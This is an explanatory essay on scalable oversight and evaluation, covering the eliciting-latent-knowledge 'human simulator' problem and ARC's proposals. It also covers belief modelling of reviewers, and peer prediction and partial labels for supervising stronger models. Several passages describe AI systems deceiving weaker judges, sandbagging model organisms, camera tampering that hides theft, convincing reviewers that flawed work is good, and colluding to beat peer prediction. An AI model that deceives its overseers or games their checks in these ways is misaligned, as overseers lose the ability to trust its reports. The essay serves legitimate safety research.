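Suppose one reply in 10,000 gives advice that could kill someone. Such replies change the approval rate by only 0.01 percentage points, so the estimate of 73 percent can still be sound. But a random sample of 400 replies has only about a 4 percent chance of including one of them. Reviewers would need to check about 30,000 replies to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. A system that writes a million replies a day would produce about 100 of these dangerous replies in that time.

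Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve this problem, because its correction depends on the errors that reviewers find in a sample. If the predictor misses every dangerous reply but the sample contains no dangerous replies, reviewers find none of those misses and the correction can't account for them. A high agreement rate doesn't rule out such misses either. If one reply in 10,000 is dangerous, a predictor that calls every reply safe is right 99.99 percent of the time.

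A predictor can still help reviewers find dangerous replies. Suppose 100 out of a million replies are dangerous, and the predictor flags 90 percent of those along with 1 percent of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then have about 10,100 flagged replies to read, including 90 dangerous ones. A random sample of the same size would contain about one dangerous reply.

The 10 dangerous replies that the predictor misses are hidden among about 990,000 other unflagged replies. Reviewers would need to check about 256,000 of these at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one dangerous reply. If they checked 400 and happened to find one, they would estimate that the predictor had missed about 2,475, far more than the actual 10. They would almost certainly find none, and then they could not tell whether it had missed 10 or 1,000.

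Evaluators can plant known dangerous replies among the ordinary ones and count how many the predictor flags. With 300 planted replies, they could estimate a detection rate of 90 percent to within about 3.4 points. But the estimate applies only to dangerous replies like the planted ones, and the predictor may do much worse on kinds that nobody thought to include.

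## Does agreement with people show that an answer is right?

Having people check a random sample of an AI system's replies can establish what share reviewers would approve, but not whether the reviewers are right. If they always miss a certain kind of error, an accurate forecast of their verdicts won't reveal it either. Agreement with people settles questions about the people themselves, but on any other question it is only as reliable as their judgment.

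### One question with two correct answers

Suppose a disease affects 1 in 1,000 people. A test detects every case but also comes back positive for 5 percent of healthy people. If someone chosen at random tests positive, what is the chance that they have the disease?

In a group of 1,000, about one person has the disease and tests positive, while about 50 healthy people also test positive. So someone who tests positive has about a 1 in 51 chance of having the disease. People often mistakenly answer 19 in 20 because the test correctly gives 19 in 20 healthy people a negative result, but this ignores how rare the disease is.

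Suppose evaluators ask 1,000 adults the question, and 15 percent choose "about 1 in 50", 25 percent choose "1 in 2" and 60 percent choose "19 in 20". The evaluators then ask three models which answer is correct and how many adults will choose each one.

| Model | Its own answer | Its forecast, in the same order | Own answer correct? | Total variation distance of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows probability but not people | 1 in 50 | 90%, 5%, 5% | Yes | 0.75 |
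| Knows both | 1 in 50 | 15%, 25%, 60% | Yes | 0 |
| Knows people but shares their mistake | 19 in 20 | 15%, 25%, 60% | No | 0 |

To forecast the adults' answers, a model has to predict their mistake, but it can do so without knowing that it is one. So two of the models get a perfect score on the human-response task, although only one of them understands the test. Evaluators can tell the two apart by marking the models' own answers to the test. This is easy here because anyone can check the arithmetic, but it is much harder when nobody can work out the true answer.

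The popular answer does more damage if developers train models on it. If they reward a model for agreeing with the majority about the disease, the model learns to answer 19 in 20.

### The human simulator problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes what could go wrong when a model knows more than the people who train it. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, people judge whether the forecast video looks good, and the system picks actions that lead to good-looking videos. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

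To forecast the video correctly in such a case, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The developers would therefore like to ask it whether the diamond is still there. They add a "reporter", a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions, and train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

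- A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

| Scene | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond sits untouched in plain view | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it off on camera | No | No |
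| A robber takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake image | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only when the image is fake, and the developers can't use such scenes for training because they would mislabel those scenes themselves. Ordinary human errors add to the problem. If people mislabel 2 percent of the training scenes in a predictable way, training would favor the human simulator, because it can match every label while the direct translator matches only 98 percent.

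It is fine for a model to simulate people when a human-response task calls for it. The danger is that a model asked "Is the diamond there?" will instead answer "What would people say?" A high score on human-response tasks shows that a model could make this substitution convincingly, but it doesn't show that the model actually makes it.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

A million more simple scenes would not separate the reporters, because both would label every one correctly. Extra cameras make tampering harder, but a simulator can also predict what people would believe after watching all the cameras. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to get better labels and find a possible failure in each:

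- **A human operator tries to fool other people and then labels the scene.** The operator knows about the tampering, so a reporter that simulates the onlookers would be wrong. But a reporter could instead simulate a person who thinks of every trick a human could devise. It would still miss tricks that depend on physics no human understands.
- **AI assistants teach the labelers more about the world.** The reporter could then simulate the better-informed labelers. Teaching people everything the predictor has learned might also take far more computation than training the predictor did.
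- **People adopt whatever picture of the world best predicts the video.** That picture might contain nothing they recognize as a diamond, so they couldn't use it to answer the question.

Christiano and colleagues count a method as a failure if they can imagine any plausible case where it fails, so these arguments do not show that failure is likely. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns part of the argument into theorems. In one example, a model learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict either correctness or the engineer's opinion. The difference appears only later, on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to see.

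They prove two results about models that earn the highest possible reward under the conditions they face. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every such model simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided that it doesn't favor any of the models that perform equally well. The second result doesn't give the probability of getting a simulator. It also doesn't rule out methods that favor one kind of model over another by examining how models reach their answers.

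### The proposed ways out

Many proposals try to train a direct translator instead of a simulator by penalizing something that only a simulator should need. A simulator has to reproduce a whole person's reasoning, so developers might favor the simpler or faster reporter. But if the predictor represents the world very differently from the way we do, translating could be more work than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues thought penalizing computation was more promising than their other ideas, and could not rule out a version that works.

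Their organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), then ran a contest for other ideas. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One prizewinning idea was to penalize reporters whose answers change abruptly. Suppose a robber hides the theft by raising a screen in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. The translator answers "stolen" every time, while the simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe" once the screen is too fast to see. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that represents the world in sentences. Adding the word "not" is a tiny internal change with a large effect on the meaning, so an honest translator's answers would also change abruptly.

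The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since concentrated on understanding the predictor itself. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes distinguishing a model's predictions that the diamond will stay in the vault from its predictions of tampering that only makes the diamond appear to be there. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, now wants to find step-by-step explanations of how neural networks produce their behavior and use them to predict when a model will stop telling the truth. In *Returning to ARC*, he puts the chance of achieving the most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. He also thinks there is a 70 to 80 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods will keep working until AI is broadly superhuman, so a complete solution may not be needed by then.

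Other researchers are trying to change the training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) exposes a model to oversight of varying quality and tells it which quality applies, so that developers can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would accept. This might draw out knowledge that the model would otherwise leave out of its answers. But no training label comes from an ideal evaluator, so the model could still learn to predict what a somewhat better-informed person would accept instead of reporting its own knowledge.

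Researchers also need models to test such methods on. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained models to underperform when they predict that the overseer doesn't know the answer. The models also had to resist attempts to extract the knowledge while retaining it, since a method can't recover knowledge that a model has lost. The strongest of these models resisted much better than earlier ones. This is progress in building tests, but none of the methods described here yet guarantees a direct translator.

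### Where people are the authority

For some questions, we want a human simulator. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to free up space on a laptop, and the assistant considers deleting old photographs. If we ask the owner whether they would object, their answer will be right or nearly right, although people sometimes misjudge how they will feel. An assistant that can't predict the objection may do harm while following its instructions. Predicting what people want, intend or would object to is therefore part of behaving well, and evaluators can test it by asking people.

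Most human feedback mixes such preferences with beliefs that may be false. A reviewer's approval of a piece of code depends on what they want from code and what they think this code does. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose separating the two. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know that a viewer believed the hand was holding the ball, they can treat the feedback as approval of grasping rather than of what the hand did.

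Lang and Forré describe both the situation and the reviewer's belief as lists of features, each with a strength:

reviewer's score = Σ (value of feature × strength the reviewer believes it has)

true value = Σ (value of feature × strength it really has)

One of their examples concerns code with a security vulnerability that the reviewer overlooks. With made-up scores, it works like this:

| Code | What it contains | What the reviewer believes | Reviewer's score |
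|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works, has a vulnerability | Works, no vulnerability | 4 |
| B | Works, has a vulnerability | Works, has a vulnerability | −6 |

Ordinary training would reward the model for writing code A. If developers know what the reviewer believed, they can conclude from the feedback on A that working code is worth 4, and from the feedback on B that a vulnerability is worth −10. The true value of A is therefore 4 − 10 = −6. Without B, the feedback would be consistent with any opinion of vulnerabilities, even a favorable one, because the reviewer never knowingly rated one.

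The calculation requires developers to know that code A has a vulnerability and that the reviewer missed it. Lang and Forré first assume that developers know this. They then prove that developers don't need the exact features people think in, as long as the developers' model of people's beliefs can represent the same values and feedback and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest using large AI models to build this model of beliefs, but their work is theoretical, and they leave tests with real reviewers to others. If the AI model that supplies the facts about the code is itself a human simulator, its output will leave out the vulnerability that the reviewer missed.

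Developers could also use predicted mistakes as warnings. They would ask a model whether some code has a vulnerability and, separately, whether the reviewer will report one. If the model answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, the code needs a second look. A human simulator would give the same answer to both questions and never trigger this warning, so the absence of warnings doesn't show that the code is safe. Developers could test the method by planting vulnerabilities, but only of kinds that somebody understands.

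The same knowledge could help a system get bad work past its reviewers. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study in which language models convinced people with little time or expertise that answers and programs were better than they were.

### Supervising a stronger system

Experiments on oversight have given encouraging results when the stronger system wasn't trying to deceive anyone. In a 2022 test by Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant answered exam and reading questions better than either the assistant alone or people without it. Participants could question the assistant and reject answers that made no sense.

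Deception makes supervision much harder. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) instructed some models to give deceptive answers and had smaller models judge them. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's scores identified honest answers less accurately than random guessing. The tested models are weak by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters, and a human judge may notice things that a small model misses. Still, the result suggests that a judge's opinion alone is unreliable when the system under test has a reason to mislead.

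### Two ways to do without a full key

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* offers an alternative, partial labels, in which specialists only rule out wrong options. Ruling out one option provides less information than naming the right one, so evaluators need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many labels to get an equally precise estimate, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. That is 3.5 times as many with four options and 80 percent accuracy, but 71 times as many with 16 options and 20 percent accuracy. On medical abstracts, the method estimated a model's accuracy at 68.8 percent, close to the 70.4 percent from full labels. On a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, it gave 10.8 percent with a standard deviation of 16.5 points, while full labels gave 19.4 percent with a standard deviation of 7.1 points.

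The researchers made the partial labels in these tests from existing answer keys instead of asking specialists, so they did not measure how often experts wrongly rule out the right answer. Such mistakes would matter a lot because the accuracy formula multiplies them by one less than the number of options. If experts rule out the right answer on 2 percent of the questions, a perfect model will appear 94 percent accurate with four options and 70 percent accurate with 16.

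Peer prediction, the method that Qiu and colleagues propose, needs no human answers. It scores a model by how much its answer helps predict another model's answer:

1. Several models answer the same question.
2. A separate model, called the expert although it may be very weak, estimates the probability of one model's answer.
3. The expert reads a second model's answer and makes the estimate again.
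4. The second model's score is the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one.

The second model scores 0.69 if the probability rises from 20 to 40 percent, and −0.69 if it falls from 20 to 10 percent. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no model can expect to gain by misreporting its belief while the others are honest. The idea is that an informed model can help predict a less informed one's answers, including its mistakes, but not the other way around.

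In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then used peer prediction scores to train it to be truthful again. The scores came from an expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters, yet this training restored most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge model with 7 billion parameters.

A small expert may work well because it can't answer the question alone and has to rely on what it reads. In another test, the correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so correct answers tended to score lower with the larger expert. How well the method works also depends on the subject. Across topics, average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

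Collusion is another weakness. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the models were deceptive. A much smaller expert did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive.

An honest mistake can spread in a similar way. Suppose most of the models answer the disease question with 19 in 20. A weak expert that reads the correct answer, 1 in 50, may predict that the other models will give the same answer, and the only correct model would then lose points. A better expert might infer that a model able to solve the problem can also predict the mistake that others will make.

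| | Partial expert labels | Peer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Source of information | Specialists who rule out options | Other models' answers |
| Result | An estimate of accuracy | A ranking of models or answers |
| Suitable questions | Multiple choice | Multiple choice and free text |
| Main danger | Experts rule out right answers | Models deceive together or share a mistake |

Partial labels are better when specialists are reliable within their own fields, because the labels link the estimate to something outside the models. Evaluators can use peer prediction where no expert can rule anything out, but they should first try it on similar questions with known answers, which is how Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert. Neither method removes the human simulator problem, since a model could still behave differently on questions that nobody can check.

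### What a good score is evidence of

A model that accurately forecasts new human responses has information about the people who gave them. If the items are about what people want or would object to, the model also has information it needs to treat them well.

A model that knows what people will object to won't necessarily use that knowledge well. A fraudster also needs to know what victims will object to. To learn about a model's values, evaluators have to watch what it does. They could ask it which actions a user would object to, then, in a separate session, give it a task where those actions are the easiest way to succeed. If it takes them anyway, the problem is not a lack of knowledge about people.

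To test whether a model is honest, evaluators have to compare what it says with what it believes. They can get some evidence from questions that most people get wrong but whose answers are available from another source. For example, they could give a model proofs with gaps that mathematicians tend to miss but Lean rejects. If the model predicts that mathematicians will approve a proof but says it is invalid, it isn't simply repeating their opinion. But this is evidence only about proofs that someone can check. According to the theorems of Friedl and colleagues, a model could pass every such test and still answer differently on other questions.

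A model's score for predicting people's judgments is only as reliable a measure of correctness as the judgments themselves. If reviewers judge 90 percent of a set of proofs correctly, a model that reproduces their verdicts perfectly also judges 90 percent correctly. The model may predict their verdicts just as well on proofs that no reviewer can follow, but nobody can tell how often those verdicts are right.
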